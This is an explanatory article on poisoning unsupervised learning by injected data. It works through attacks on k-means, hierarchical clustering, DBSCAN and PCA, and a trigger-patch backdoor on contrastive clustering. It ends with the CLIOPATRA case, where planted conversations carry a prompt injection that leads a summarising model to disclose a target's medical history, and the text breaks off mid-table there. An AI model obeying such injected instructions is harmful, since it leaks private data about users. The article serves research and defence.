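# Attacks by injected data on clustering, principal component analysis and matrix completion, and the defences against them

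## What can an attacker gain by adding data that has no labels?

Unsupervised learning looks for structure in data without labels, which means that nobody has marked each record with a right answer. For example, a shop that wants to sort its customers into types has no list of true types to learn from, so it groups customers who make similar purchases. Three widely used families of methods are clustering, which sorts records into groups; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which the data vary most; and matrix completion, which fills in the blanks of a large table, such as the ratings that viewers have not yet given to films.

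Much of the data these methods learn from comes from strangers. Film services take ratings from anyone with an account, and security researchers collect malware with honeypots, which are machines deliberately left open to infection. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* that an attacker can easily submit a few samples in such settings without access to the rest of the data. This is called an injection attack, which adds new records to a dataset, without changing the existing ones, to alter what a method learns from it.

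### Three methods and what each one minimises

The best-known clustering method is k-means. It takes a number of clusters K and looks for K centres that minimise the average squared distance from each record x to c(x), the centre nearest to it:

$$\frac{\|x_1-c(x_1)\|^2+\|x_2-c(x_2)\|^2+\dots+\|x_n-c(x_n)\|^2}{n}$$

The algorithm, as von Luxburg (2010) describes it in *Clustering stability*, assigns every record to the closest centre, then moves every centre to the mean of its records, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It may stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Market researchers use this kind of clustering to divide customers into segments.

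Single-linkage clustering starts with every record on its own and keeps joining the two closest clusters, where the distance between clusters A and B is the distance between their two nearest members:

$$D(A,B)=\min_{a\in A,\;b\in B}\|a-b\|$$

The result is a tree of mergers, and cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the clusters. Security analysts have used this method widely, for instance to group malware into families. In density-based methods, of which DBSCAN is the standard example, a record is a core point if at least m records lie within a radius r of it. These methods chain together core points that lie within r of one another, and treat records with no core point within that distance as noise. A city can use them to find the places where accidents are concentrated.

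PCA takes records that have already had their mean subtracted and looks for a flat subspace of low dimension that loses as little as possible when the records drop onto it. If Q is the projection onto that subspace, PCA minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-Qx_i\|^2$$

which amounts to keeping as much variance as possible. The winning subspace is the principal subspace. A geneticist who plots people on two axes, after measuring thousands of markers for each, has usually run PCA. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) lists chemometrics, computer vision and engineering as other users, and notes that PCA is often only the first step, with clustering to follow. An error at this stage therefore passes into whatever comes next.

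Matrix completion by low-rank factorisation gives each user i a short vector u and each item j a short vector v, called latent factors, whose product predicts the rating. It fits them to the ratings that exist (the set Ω below), with a penalty λ that keeps the vectors small:

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}(r_{ij}-u_i\cdot v_j)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_i\|u_i\|^2+\sum_j\|v_j\|^2\Big)$$

A streaming service can then predict how a viewer would rate a film that she has never opened.

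### The mean, the median and the breakdown point

Three of these formulas use squares, which let an attacker gain more influence by placing points farther away. The simplest example is the mean of a list of numbers, which is the value c that minimises the sum of (x − c)². At the minimum the differences x − c sum to zero, so each number pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance from it. The median minimises the sum of |x − c| instead, so every number pulls on it with the same force, whatever its distance.

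Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, take five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If somebody misplaces a decimal point and writes 63.1 for 6.31, the mean jumps to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. An attacker who can only add a record, not change an existing one, can shift the mean just as far and can choose where it ends up. To move the mean of n values from x̄ to a target T, the attacker adds a record with the value (n + 1)T − nx̄. For the five original measurements and a target of 10, that value is 28.55, and the median of the resulting six values is 6.295.

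The breakdown point measures this difference. It is the smallest contamination fraction ε, the share of all records that the attacker controls, that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean of N honest values, one added record is enough, so the breakdown point is 1/(N + 1), which *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) describes as the worst possible value. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for an estimator that shifts when the data shift. The comparison only makes sense among such estimators, because one that ignores the data and always returns 7 has a perfect breakdown point of 1.

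A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays within some bound. Suppose the honest values follow a normal distribution and an attacker supplies 10 per cent of all records, placing them far to the right. About 55.6 per cent of the honest values then lie below the median, which is 0.14 standard deviations too high. That shift is harmless for some purposes, but it may be enough for an attacker who needs to tip a close decision.

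Throwing out odd values first can fail because an outlier also distorts the standard deviation used to detect it. In the example with 63.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value's usual score (its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation) is then 1.79, below the customary threshold of 2.5. Statisticians call this masking. Rousseeuw and Hubert instead measure distance from the median, on a scale based on the median distance to the median, which gives the same value a score of 1,277.5.

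The same arithmetic applies to the larger methods. For six records at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the k-means formula with K = 2 puts the centres at 1 and 11. If an attacker adds a record at 30, keeping the two groups and assigning the new record to the upper one gives a total squared distance of about 275. Giving the new record its own centre and merging the six original records into one group gives only 154, so this second grouping is the better solution under the formula. Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, studied clustering by fitting a mixture of normal distributions, a method closely related to k-means. The paper found that when the number of clusters is fixed, a single extreme added point can move at least one cluster's centre arbitrarily far.

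For PCA, suppose 950 honest records have a variance of 10 along their main direction and 1 along another. An attacker can give the other direction the larger variance by adding 50 forged records a little over 13 units out along it, half on each side. A single forged record among a thousand would have to be about 95 units out, so adding more records lets the attacker make each one less conspicuous. In matrix completion with one latent factor, no penalty and every user's factor equal to 1, an item's factor is the mean of its ratings. Four fake ratings of 5 would then raise a film with four honest ratings of 2 to 3.5.

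Single-linkage and density-based clustering don't use squared distances, so an attacker gains little by placing a record far away and more by placing it between clusters. If the single-linkage tree for the six records above is cut at a height of 5, the gap of 8 between 2 and 10 keeps the groups apart. Adding one record at 6 leaves two gaps of 4, and everything becomes one cluster. This record, called a bridge point, sits exactly at the mean of the honest data, so a filter for extreme values would not remove it. Against a density-based method, the attacker needs more records, enough to make the bridge dense. Hennig found a similar weakness in mixture methods that choose the number of clusters. These methods can give far outliers their own cluster, which limits the damage, but points added inside the honest region can make them choose too few clusters.

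### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. They designed this scheme for clustering, but little of it is specific to clustering.

An attacker may want to make the result useless for everyone, which is an attack on availability. In an attack on integrity, the attacker wants certain records placed in the wrong group while the rest of the result stays the same, so that nobody notices. Biggio and colleagues call this obfuscation, and a malware author could use it to have a new sample grouped with another family. An attacker may also violate privacy by using the groups to learn something about the people behind the data, as in a later attack on Clio, Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations with its AI assistant.

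An attacker's knowledge can include the data, the features computed from each record, the algorithm and its settings. An attacker who lacks the actual data can often gather a substitute from the same source, for example by running her own honeypot. Biggio and colleagues assume perfect knowledge in their experiments on malware and handwritten digits to measure the worst case. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows everything, including any defence, a grey-box attacker as one who knows the model but not the defence, and a black-box attacker as one who can at most send queries. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs records to evade it.

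The attacker's capability is limited to adding at most m records, with feature values inside some permitted range. If she must disguise something that still has to work, such as a piece of malware, there is also a limit on how far she may alter it. This is still injection, since she alters only her own records. She also has to produce a real object with the features the attack calls for, which is easy when a feature is a count of web requests and can be hard when it is the output of a long computation. These limits have hardly changed in later work. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which concerns clustering by neural networks, lets its attacker inject a small share of the records in a training set from weakly curated sources, and gives her no other access.

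With these parts in place the attack becomes an optimisation problem. Let C be the clustering of the honest data D, and let f_D(D ∪ A′) be the clustering after the attacker adds the records A′, looking only at where the honest records end up. An attacker on availability solves

$$\max_{A'}\; d_c\big(C,\,f_D(D\cup A')\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |A'|\le m$$

where the distance d_c depends on how many pairs of records are together in one clustering and apart in the other. The bridge point at 6 changes 9 of the 15 honest pairs. For obfuscation the attacker writes down the clustering that she would like to see and minimises the distance to it.

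### How much of the data, and which part

Studies give attackers different powers, so results from one study do not always apply to another. A perturbation attack alters records already in the dataset. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes one aimed at image generators. In a simple case, the attacker changes two records with two yes-or-no features from (no, yes) and (yes, no) to (yes, yes) and (no, no). The totals for each feature stay the same, but the two features now occur together more often. PCA relies on such associations. An injection attack adds records, which a defender could notice from the size of the dataset, but when collection is open nobody knows how many records to expect.

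In the oldest formal model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, an attacker adds a share ε of records without having seen the honest ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses the harsher strong contamination model, in which the attacker inspects the clean data, removes a share ε of her choice and replaces it with anything she likes. The attacker in Biggio and colleagues' work falls between the two, because she sees the data but can only add to it. A guarantee proved under strong contamination therefore also holds against her, but she may be unable to carry out an attack that relies on deleting honest records.

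Collecting more data does not fix these problems if the attacker's share, ε, stays constant. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this with two normal distributions whose means differ by an amount proportional to ε. The attacker can add different noise to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No method can then tell which mean is the true one, even from infinitely many records. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" for this reason.

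It also matters whether the false data fill whole records or scattered cells. In row corruption, entire records are false, as when an attacker invents accounts. In entry corruption, scattered single values are wrong, as when sensors fail. *Cellwise Outliers* (Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2026) calculates that if each cell is bad with probability ε, a record of d values contains at least one bad cell with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. If 5 per cent of cells are bad, this affects 51 per cent of records with 14 variables. With 70 variables it affects 97 per cent, so a method that discards suspect rows would have almost nothing left.

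Taking the median of each column separately gives an estimate of the centre that withstands bad values in nearly half of every column, but it does worse against forged rows. Diakonikolas and Kane note that if a fraction ε of the rows is forged, the error in d dimensions can grow in proportion to ε√d, because the forged rows can all be displaced in the same direction and the small shifts in each column add up. The forged rows need not look strange individually. In 10,000 dimensions, an ordinary record from a standard normal distribution lies about 100 units from the centre. If 5 per cent of the records are forgeries that also lie 100 units out, but all in one direction, they shift the mean by 5 units.

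### No right answer to check against

When data has labels, the damage from an attack eventually shows. Ramirez and colleagues, whose survey deals with classifiers, describe a poisoning attack's success as the accuracy the model loses on test data. Defenders can also use accuracy. Reject On Negative Impact, a defence that Mohus and colleagues mention, discards training samples that make a classifier less accurate. Neither the measure nor the defence is available for clustering because, as von Luxburg writes, there is no ground truth to test a clustering against. The distance d_c above compares the result with the clustering that the honest data alone would have given, but a defender who has only the mixed data does not have that clustering.

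Unusual records can also occur without an attack. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot 28 animal species by body weight and brain weight, and three dinosaurs stand well apart from the rest. In a cluster of 47 stars, four giant stars pull the least-squares line so far that it slopes down, although the main band of stars slopes up. All seven records are correct and arguably the most interesting in their datasets, so an analyst who deleted every unusual group as a precaution would also delete discoveries.

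Analysts often check stability instead of accuracy. They draw random subsamples of the data, or add random noise to it, then cluster each version and see whether the results agree. Stability can mislead even without an attacker. Von Luxburg gives an example with three clusters, two of them close together. If k-means with K = 2 finds the true minimum of its objective, it joins the close pair every time, so the result is perfectly stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

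The test is even less informative when there is an attacker. Biggio and colleagues accept that a stable clustering is safe against untargeted disturbances such as Gaussian noise, but an attacker's records are not random. In ten dimensions, with every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, a random record falls within 0.1 of a given interior point on every feature about once in ten million tries, whereas an attacker can place a record there on the first attempt. Subsampling does not reliably remove such records either. If the attacker puts three records near 6 in the earlier example instead of one, a random subsample of 80 per cent of the data omits all three less than once in a hundred draws, so at least part of the bridge almost always remains.

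## How few injected points does it take to break a clustering?

The number of records an attacker needs depends far more on the clustering rule than on the size of the dataset. One record in 101 can be enough to break a k-means clustering, and two in about a thousand broke up a single-linkage clustering of handwritten digits. At one plausible setting of DBSCAN, eight forged records can join two clusters in a dataset of any size.

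### k-means and the faraway record

Suppose 50 honest records lie at 0 and 50 at 10, and an analyst runs k-means with K = 2. The true grouping has a total squared distance of zero. Now an attacker adds one record at x, somewhere to the right of 10. If the new record joins the group at 10, it drags that group's centre a little to the right, and the total becomes

$$\frac{50}{51}(x-10)^2$$

The alternative is to give the new record its own centre and group all the honest records around 5. The sum of squared distances is then 100 × 5² = 2,500 wherever x is. When x is above about 60.5, this sum is smaller than the first grouping's, so the best k-means solution merges the two true clusters.

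A record that far out would catch an analyst's eye. More records can do the same work from closer in, because m records at x cost

$$\frac{50m}{50+m}(x-10)^2$$

if they stay with the upper group. Eight records at 30 cost 2,759, more than 2,500, so again the true clusters merge. Seven would cost 2,456 and fail. The attacker has gone from 1 per cent of the data to 7.4 per cent and has moved her records 30 units closer.

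The results above are for the minimum of the formula, which the usual algorithm may not reach. If it starts with centres at 0 and 10, the eight records at 30 pull the upper centre only to 12.8, so every honest record stays with its old centre and the algorithm stops at the true grouping. From that start, a single forged record would have to lie beyond 520 to change the grouping. But if one of the starting centres is a forged record, the algorithm ends at the attacker's grouping. The chance of this is about one in seven when two starting centres are drawn at random from the 108 records. Analysts usually guard against bad starts by running the algorithm several times and keeping the result with the lowest value of the formula, but here ten runs raise the attacker's chance to about 79 per cent. Biggio and colleagues remark that this dependence on the starting point makes it almost impossible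 to predict reliably how the output of k-means will respond to a change in the data.

The attacker also needs to place records outside the honest range, here 0 to 10. If the analyst rejects such records, no number of forgeries can merge the two groups, because on a line, a k-means cluster that contains both 0 and 10 also contains everything in between, leaving no points for the second centre. Biggio and colleagues suspected that methods based on averages or on density might withstand this sort of sabotage better than single-linkage, but they did not test this and did not expect the same methods to resist obfuscation.

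### Single-linkage and the bridge

For single-linkage, the method they did test, analysts usually draw the mergers as a tree called a dendrogram. Each record is a leaf at the bottom, and each merger is a horizontal bar whose height is the distance between the two groups it joins. Cutting the tree into k clusters removes the top k − 1 bars. The height of each removed bar is set by a single pair of records, the closest two with one in each group.

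In principle, the attacker could place a record anywhere in the space, and she has no formula that predicts the damage from a given position. Biggio and colleagues noticed that the best position usually lay in a gap between two clusters that were already fairly close, so they shortened the search to k − 1 candidate bridge points, one in each gap opened by the cut into k clusters. The attack greedily adds the most harmful candidate, updates the clustering and repeats with a new list of candidates.

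The attacker can choose among the candidates in three ways. "Bridge (Best)" reruns the clustering for each candidate, which is slow. "Bridge (Hard)" skips the reruns and assumes that the candidate will join its two neighbours. "Bridge (Soft)" gives every record a probability of belonging to each cluster, which lets the attacker begin a bridge between two large clusters even though the first record won't connect them.

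How much harm a bridge does depends on where the analyst cuts the tree. In the earlier example, with six honest records at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12 and a forged record at 6, a cut at 5 merges everything, but a cut at 3 recovers the two honest groups and leaves the forged record on its own. To defeat an analyst who can lower the cut, the attacker has to fill the gap as densely as the clusters, with seven records at the whole numbers from 3 to 9. Neighbouring records are then all 1 apart, so the analyst must choose between one big cluster, which gets 9 of the 15 honest pairs wrong, and a separate cluster for every record, which gets 6 wrong.

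Biggio and colleagues gave the defender even more help by having their program choose, after each injected record, the number of clusters that brought the result closest to the clean clustering. A real analyst would not have the clean clustering, so their results are a lower bound on the damage. Most of that damage is fragmentation.

### Bananas, malware and digits

They ran the attack five times on each of three datasets, with an attacker who knew everything. The first was a standard artificial set of banana-shaped clouds in two dimensions. The second held malware described by six features of its web traffic, such as the number of requests and the average length of the addresses. The third held images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature. The last two columns below show the average number of pieces that the worst-hit original cluster broke into,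 first with forged records placed at random and then with Bridge (Soft).

| Data | Honest records | Injected, at most | Clusters before | Clusters after | Pieces, random | Pieces, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 80 | 20 (20%) | 4 | 7 to 14 | 1.15 | 3.85 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 (5%) | about 9 | 20 to 25 | 1.00 | 2.76 |
| Digits | 990 | 10 (1%) | 3 | 100 | 1.00 | 33.9 |

Random records did some harm in two dimensions, where a random point has a fair chance of landing in a gap between clusters. They did none on the malware and digit data, because each one was far from everything else and the algorithm put it in its own cluster, without changing how the original records were grouped. A random image of 784 pixels is visual noise, whereas the first bridge images looked like blends of the two digits they were meant to connect.

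On the digits, two forged images, 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough to raise the number of clusters to 100, the most the program allowed. High dimension protects against careless attackers but helps careful ones, and the likely reason it helped here is that even images of the same digit lie far apart. A forged image halfway between two clusters splits the gap between them in half. If each half is shorter than the distances that link genuine images within the clusters, no cut-off distance can separate the clusters without also breaking them up.

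The fragments were nearly pure, though. Even the most mixed final cluster drew from an average of 1.02 original clusters, so almost every fragment held a single digit. An analyst would find a hundred small groups of correctly matched images, which is inconvenient but not misleading. Fragmentation could matter more for malware, since the method that Biggio and colleagues adapted uses its clusters to generate signatures for detecting infected machines.

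### Files that have to run

The web request counts in those experiments are easy to fake. *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and colleagues, 2014) attacks a harder target, the open-source tool Malheur. Malheur runs each suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs what the program does, and then clusters the logs. In the configuration they attacked, each feature records only whether a certain kind of event occurred, and Malheur rescales every vector to length 1.

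The midpoint between two such vectors is generally not a valid vector, since a program cannot half-perform an action. Security researchers use the term "inverse feature-mapping problem" for the search for a real file with the desired features. Biggio and colleagues restricted the attacker to adding behaviour to existing malware. Removing an action could stop the program from working, and a file that does nothing malicious might never get into a malware collection.

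The attacker starts with one of the two records on either side of the gap and adds actions from the other until the result is about equally far from both. Suppose two programs each perform 10 kinds of action and have 8 in common. Their vectors are 0.63 apart, and a program that performs all 12 kinds is 0.42 from each. On the original Malheur data the cut was at 0.49 on average, so the two programs would join only through the third.

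Those data comprise 3,131 malware samples collected up to August 2009. The researchers used a random half to set the cut and attacked the other half. Bridge (Best) reduced 40 clusters to 5 when it injected 2 per cent of the samples, roughly thirty files, and to 1 at 5 per cent. This time the attack merged clusters because the cut stayed fixed at the level chosen on the first half. Random additions again had no effect.

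The attack worked less well on a second dataset, which had 657 samples from five malware families prominent in 2013. It eventually stopped making progress because the candidate bridges lay too far from both neighbouring clusters and formed clusters of their own. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the attacker had fewer options because this dataset had fewer features. There is little support for that explanation, since the two datasets had similar numbers of features (78 and 85), and the cut on the newer data was looser (0.63), which should have made bridging easier.

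The newer clustering was also damaged. The study reports that the measure of damage reached 250 and interprets this as 250 changed pairs of samples. But if the number is the matrix norm that the study defines, it is the square root of the number of changed entries in a table that lists each pair twice. A value of 250 would then mean that about 31,000 of the roughly 54,000 pairs changed.

The attacker in this study knows the data, the features, the algorithm and the cut. An attacker who didn't know the cut could guess low, but would need to inject more files. The researchers manipulated the vectors rather than the programs, and relied on earlier work for the claim that malware authors can easily fake sequences of system calls. They also turned off Malheur's option to condense the data to a few prototypes before clustering, because it would have acted like a round of complete-linkage clustering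 and required a different attack.

### When one bridge point is not enough

Complete-linkage clustering builds the same kind of tree but measures the distance between two clusters by their two farthest members:

$$D(A,B)=\max_{a\in A,\;b\in B}\|a-b\|$$

A single bridge point at 6 does not merge the groups around 1 and 11 here. The groups still have members 12 units apart, so a cut at 5 keeps them separate.

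Complete linkage is vulnerable because an injected record can change the order of the mergers. Three honest records at 0, 1 and 2.1 form one cluster if the cut is at 3, because 0 and 1 join first and 2.1 joins them at a height of 2.1. If an attacker adds a record at 4, it lies only 1.9 from the record at 2.1, so those two join first. The two pairs would then merge at a height of 4, above the cut, so the honest cluster is split. *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, a 2014 follow-up to the single-linkage work, presented an attack designed for this method and found it effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits.

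To join two clusters under DBSCAN, an attacker needs a chain of core points. *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* (Crussell and Kegelmeyer, 2015) works out how many injected points such a chain requires. Its target is AnDarwin, a tool for finding plagiarised Android apps. AnDarwin's developers had run it on 265,000 apps from 17 markets. The tool represents each app as a set of code features. The similarity of two apps is the number of features they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them, and the apps are neighbours if their similarity is at least a threshold T. A cluster with apps by more than one developer probably contains a plagiarised app.

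Suppose two apps have n features each and none in common. The attacker copies the first app and swaps s of its features for features of the second. The copy and the original now share n − s features out of n + s, which is just similar enough if

$$\frac{n-s}{n+s}=T\qquad\text{and so}\qquad s=n\,\frac{1-T}{1+T}$$

She then makes a copy of the copy, swaps another s features, and carries on until she reaches the second app. That takes (1 + T)/(1 − T) steps. The last step lands on an app that already exists, so the number of forged apps, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer call data mines, is

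$$\frac{1+T}{1-T}-1$$

This comes to 8 with T = 0.8 and 18 with T = 0.9. The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, so joining two clusters takes as many injected points among 265,000 apps as among 200.

This count holds if a core point needs only two or three records in its neighbourhood, itself included. Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, extend the argument to higher requirements. If a core point needs five records, each mine must have two others within reach on either side, so the attacker's steps must be half as long. At T = 0.8 she then needs about 17 mines, or about 35 if a core point needs nine records. She may also have to add a few at each end to turn the apps there into core points. If one app is much larger than the other, she first has to add increasingly large copies of the smaller one, each up to 1/T times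 the size of the last. At T = 0.8, a tenfold difference in size takes about ten more apps.

An analyst can therefore make the attack harder by raising the threshold, but only gradually, and a higher threshold also lets real plagiarists slip through. The injected points are also easier to produce than for Malheur. AnDarwin analyses an app's code without running it, so in principle an attacker can paste in code from another app and never run it.

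Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 randomly chosen clusters containing 1,394 apps, and compared nine ways of deciding which clusters to merge first. The test ran to roughly 1,200 injected mines, almost as many as there were real apps, but they report that even a small number of merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. Merging two honest developers' clusters makes both developers look like suspects. They call this a confidence attack because it aims to make the defender waste time on false alarms until she gives up on the tool. They found no case where a chain of mines accidentally pulled in a third cluster, which they attribute to how thinly the apps are spread over the feature space.

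### A 3 among the 6s

An obfuscation attack has to leave the rest of the clustering intact. Dutrisac and Skillicorn pointed out in 2008 that the attacker can hide records by placing them just outside the border of an existing cluster.

Biggio and colleagues tried obfuscation on the digits. To the 330 images each of 0, 1 and 6 they added 100 images of a 3, which at first formed their own cluster. The attacker wanted them in the cluster of 6s, with the rest unchanged. For each 3, called a below, she finds the nearest 6, called d, and moves a along the straight line towards d, but never by more than a set distance:

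$$a'=a+\alpha(d-a),\qquad \alpha=\min\left(1,\frac{d_{\max}}{\|d-a\|}\right)$$

The attacker again knows everything about the system and injects points into the data. The program picks the cut that best keeps the 3s apart.

With a distance limit of about 3 to 4, the algorithm returned three clusters and grouped the 3s with the 6s. Each pixel's value runs from 0 to 1, so a distance of 3.5 equals turning about 12 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered images still looked like 3s to a human eye.

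Allowing larger changes made the attack less effective. When the limit rose above 4, the algorithm went back to four clusters and separated some of the 3s again. At the middle setting, some of the altered images had stopped partway and formed a bridge for the others. With larger changes, they ended up among the 6s and left a gap where the bridge had been. Biggio and colleagues concluded, without testing it, that a cleverer attacker might alter just the few images needed for a bridge and leave the rest unchanged. Obfuscation would then take much less effort, because the attacker would not have to alter most of the hidden records.

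### Altering records that are already there

Most of the later work on clustering attacks assumes a perturbation attack instead, so its figures do not show how many records a stranger would have to add. A realistic perturbation attacker is someone who owns one of the records, such as a developer who updates her own app.

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2020), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, change a single record so that other, unmodified records end up in the wrong cluster. They call the misplaced records spill-over samples. The attacker picks the record in one cluster nearest to the centre of the other, then searches for a small change to its features that moves as many of its neighbours as possible across the boundary. The search treats the clustering algorithm as a black box, repeatedly trying a change and checking the resulting clusters.

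For k-means they prove that spill-over can occur. If a record x leaves a cluster with n members and centre c, the centre retreats by

$$\frac{\|x-c\|}{n-1}$$

and a record close to the boundary may then be nearer to the other centre. The formula also shows how small the effect is in a large cluster. In a cluster of 101 records, the loss of one that lay 10 units from the centre shifts the centre by a tenth of a unit, so only records very close to the boundary can spill over. The attack nonetheless produced several spill-over samples on all four datasets that Chhabra and colleagues tried, two of them handwritten digits. They tested k-means and Ward's method, a hierarchical method that always makes the merger which adds least to the total squared distance.

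Their attack is "black-box" in that the attacker doesn't know which algorithm the defender uses, but she has the whole dataset, the resulting clusters and an approximate version of the distance measure. She must also keep the altered record from looking like an outlier. Chhabra and colleagues measure how far the record stands out from each cluster separately, and they point out that a record far from both clusters stands out on that measure even if it lies exactly between them. A defender could use the same measure to detect a lone bridge point in a wide gap.

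In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020), Cinà and colleagues let the attacker change several records at once, again without knowing the algorithm. Against Ward's method on the same two datasets of digits, their attack produced at least as many spill-over samples as the earlier one, even with half the maximum change per feature. When they reran the earlier attack with its altered values clamped to a fixed range, fewer records spilled over. Part of its success therefore came from extreme values that a simple range check would catch.

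Both attacks have to cluster the data again for every change they try, which is slow on large datasets. *Sonic* (2024) speeds up the search by testing changes on a faster substitute algorithm, so the attacker doesn't have to run the real target at every step, though she still needs the data. The main target is HDBSCAN*, a hierarchical relative of DBSCAN. In one example, the attacker moves two records from their own cluster towards another, and HDBSCAN* merges the two clusters. The moved records act as bridge points, but they come from the existing data.

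Neural networks that cluster images can be attacked in a different way, because they learn from one set of images and then sort new ones. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* describes its attack as injecting samples, but its formal definition replaces clean images with altered copies of them. The dataset stays the same size, so this is also a perturbation attack.

Contrastive clustering trains a network on two randomly altered versions of each image, which may be cropped, flipped or recoloured. Training rewards the network for representing both versions in the same way and for assigning them to clusters consistently. The attacker pastes a small coloured patch, the trigger, onto some of the training images. If the patch survives the cropping and recolouring, it is easier to match across the two versions than a dog or a ship, and the network learns to associate it with a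 particular cluster. When the attacker later pastes the patch onto a new image, the network tends to assign that image to the same cluster, whatever it depicts.

When 5 per cent of the training images in STL-10, a set of 13,000 images in ten categories, were doctored, the network sorted 78.7 per cent of clean images correctly but only 9.3 per cent of images with a trigger patch. Doctoring the same share of ImageNet-10, also 13,000 images in ten categories, had little effect, with accuracy of 88.9 per cent on clean images and 86.8 per cent on triggered ones. With 20 per cent doctored, accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images was still 58.4 per cent. The patch did almost nothing to a network trained on clean data, so the harm came from the doctored training images. A defender who checks only clean images would usually see nothing wrong, but on a set of dog breeds, doctoring 10 per cent of the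 images lowered accuracy on clean images from 36.6 to 25.1 per cent.

The paper describes a white-box attacker who knows the network and its training objective, and a black-box attacker who trains a substitute on similar data. Neither is supposed to have labels, but in the main experiments each category had its own trigger, and the test images carried the trigger of a different category. This setup required knowing each image's category, and the paper says that it used this information for the controlled experiment. Using a trigger for only one category requires much less of the attacker. With 10 per cent of ImageNet-10 images doctored, accuracy on triggered images fell from 89.3 to 80.5 per cent when one category had a trigger, and from 88.4 to 73.3 per cent when every category had one.

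## Can injected conversations make a clustering reveal private data?

An attacker can inject records that make a clustering's results reveal what is in someone else's record. The attacker need not want to damage or redirect the clustering. Researchers have shown this on a copy of Anthropic's tool Clio.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its AI assistant, Claude, without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out private details. Software turns each answer into a vector, so that conversations on similar subjects lie close together, and k-means groups the vectors. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in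 each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again with instructions to omit anything private. Finally, a model rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy, and Clio removes the clusters that score 1 or 2.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the topics with 94 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for random guessing. In a privacy check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private information. Their definition of private information is broad and includes facts about a village of 100 people.

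They rely on several imperfect layers of protection rather than a mathematical guarantee, which they consider hard to apply to free text. They acknowledge that personal details might still slip through several layers at once, and that a summary might expose a small community. In the blog post *Research highlight*, Ted, a privacy consultant, points out that they missed data poisoning entirely. Their check measured how much leaks from ordinary traffic, not how much leaks when somebody is trying to cause a leak.

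### When the attacker supplies the crowd

The minimum cluster size resembles an older rule called k-anonymity, and *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, describes Clio's protection as loosely based on that rule. A table is k-anonymous if every row shares its identifying details, such as age, sex and postcode, with at least k − 1 other rows. Someone who looks for a neighbour in the table then finds at least k candidates and cannot tell which one is the neighbour.

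This reasoning fails if the attacker wrote the other rows herself. Suppose a hospital publishes figures only for groups of at least 50 patients, and an attacker knows that her target is a man of 52 from a certain town. She registers 49 fictitious men of 52 from the same town, all healthy. The hospital then reports 50 men, one of them with diabetes, and she knows he is her target. The group meets the rule although it contains only one real person. Raising the minimum to 500 would make her invent 499 patients, but the attack would still work. Ted writes that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity is vulnerable to active attacks like this.

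Clio makes the attack harder by counting accounts as well as conversations, so the attacker needs many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report finding and banning networks of automated accounts on Claude, so people do obtain accounts in bulk. But the researchers found those networks by running Clio without its size limits, which might also expose a batch of near-identical planted conversations.

Clio also publishes descriptions instead of counts. A description of 50 conversations would normally leave out one patient's diabetes, so the attacker needs some way to get it included.

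### The Cliopatra attack

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) makes a clustering reveal private data through prompt injection, which means hiding text in the data that a language model then follows as an instruction. The attacker plants conversations that repeat what she already knows about her target, so that k-means groups them with the target's conversation. The planted conversations also contain an instruction that remains in the first summary and leads the next model to mention any medical history in the cluster, where the only medical history is the target's.

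The researchers ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. They had Claude write 100 target chats from invented patient profiles covering 47 diseases. In one, a carer asks about an 18-year-old with a history of bacterial meningitis who now has a fever and a stiff neck. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, which models Clio used, and how many conversations went into each description. Each description used 50 conversations, so the attacker planted 49, about 5 per cent of the data.

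A language model that saw only the age, gender and symptom guessed the right disease for 22 per cent of the patients. The table shows what the attack added, as a percentage of the target chats.

| Models used in the copy of Clio | Disease still present after the first summary | Disease identified, guesses included | Answers given when the attacker never guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73 | 81 | 65 |
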